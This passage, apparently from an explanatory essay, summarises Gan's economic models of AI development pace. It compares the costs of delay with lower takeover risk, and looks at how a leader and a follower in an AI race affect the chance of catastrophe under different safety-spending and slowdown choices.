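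Most of the reductions in Gan's models are far larger than that. Gan also assumes a larger loss from waiting, 3% of the final value a year, and still finds that companies bound by a common rule would choose a climb of almost six years. But someone who puts the risk of takeover at 1%, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should expect a year's delay to lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, and so to lead to more deaths than it prevents. This comparison counts only people alive today. Giving weight to future generations would make caution much more attractive, because they could lose everything in a takeover and would lose very little from a short delay.

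Rivals who do not slow down are a more immediate problem. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one overtakes it, the window may barely lengthen, and the careless developer will have the strongest systems. Even a leader that stays ahead can slow down too much. In Gan's two-country model, a leader that keeps a steady pace and spends a quarter of its computing power on safety does best by putting 5% into research on stronger AI, which gives a 41% chance of catastrophe. If it cuts that research to 0.85%, the least that keeps it ahead, the chance rises to 67%, and almost all of that risk comes from the follower.

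The timing of a one-sided slowdown also matters. If the leader caps its monthly hazard, it slows mainly in the late stages of AI development, and the follower can catch up when both have extremely capable AI. The chance of catastrophe then rises from 80% to 97%. The same cap lowers the risk when no other country is racing.
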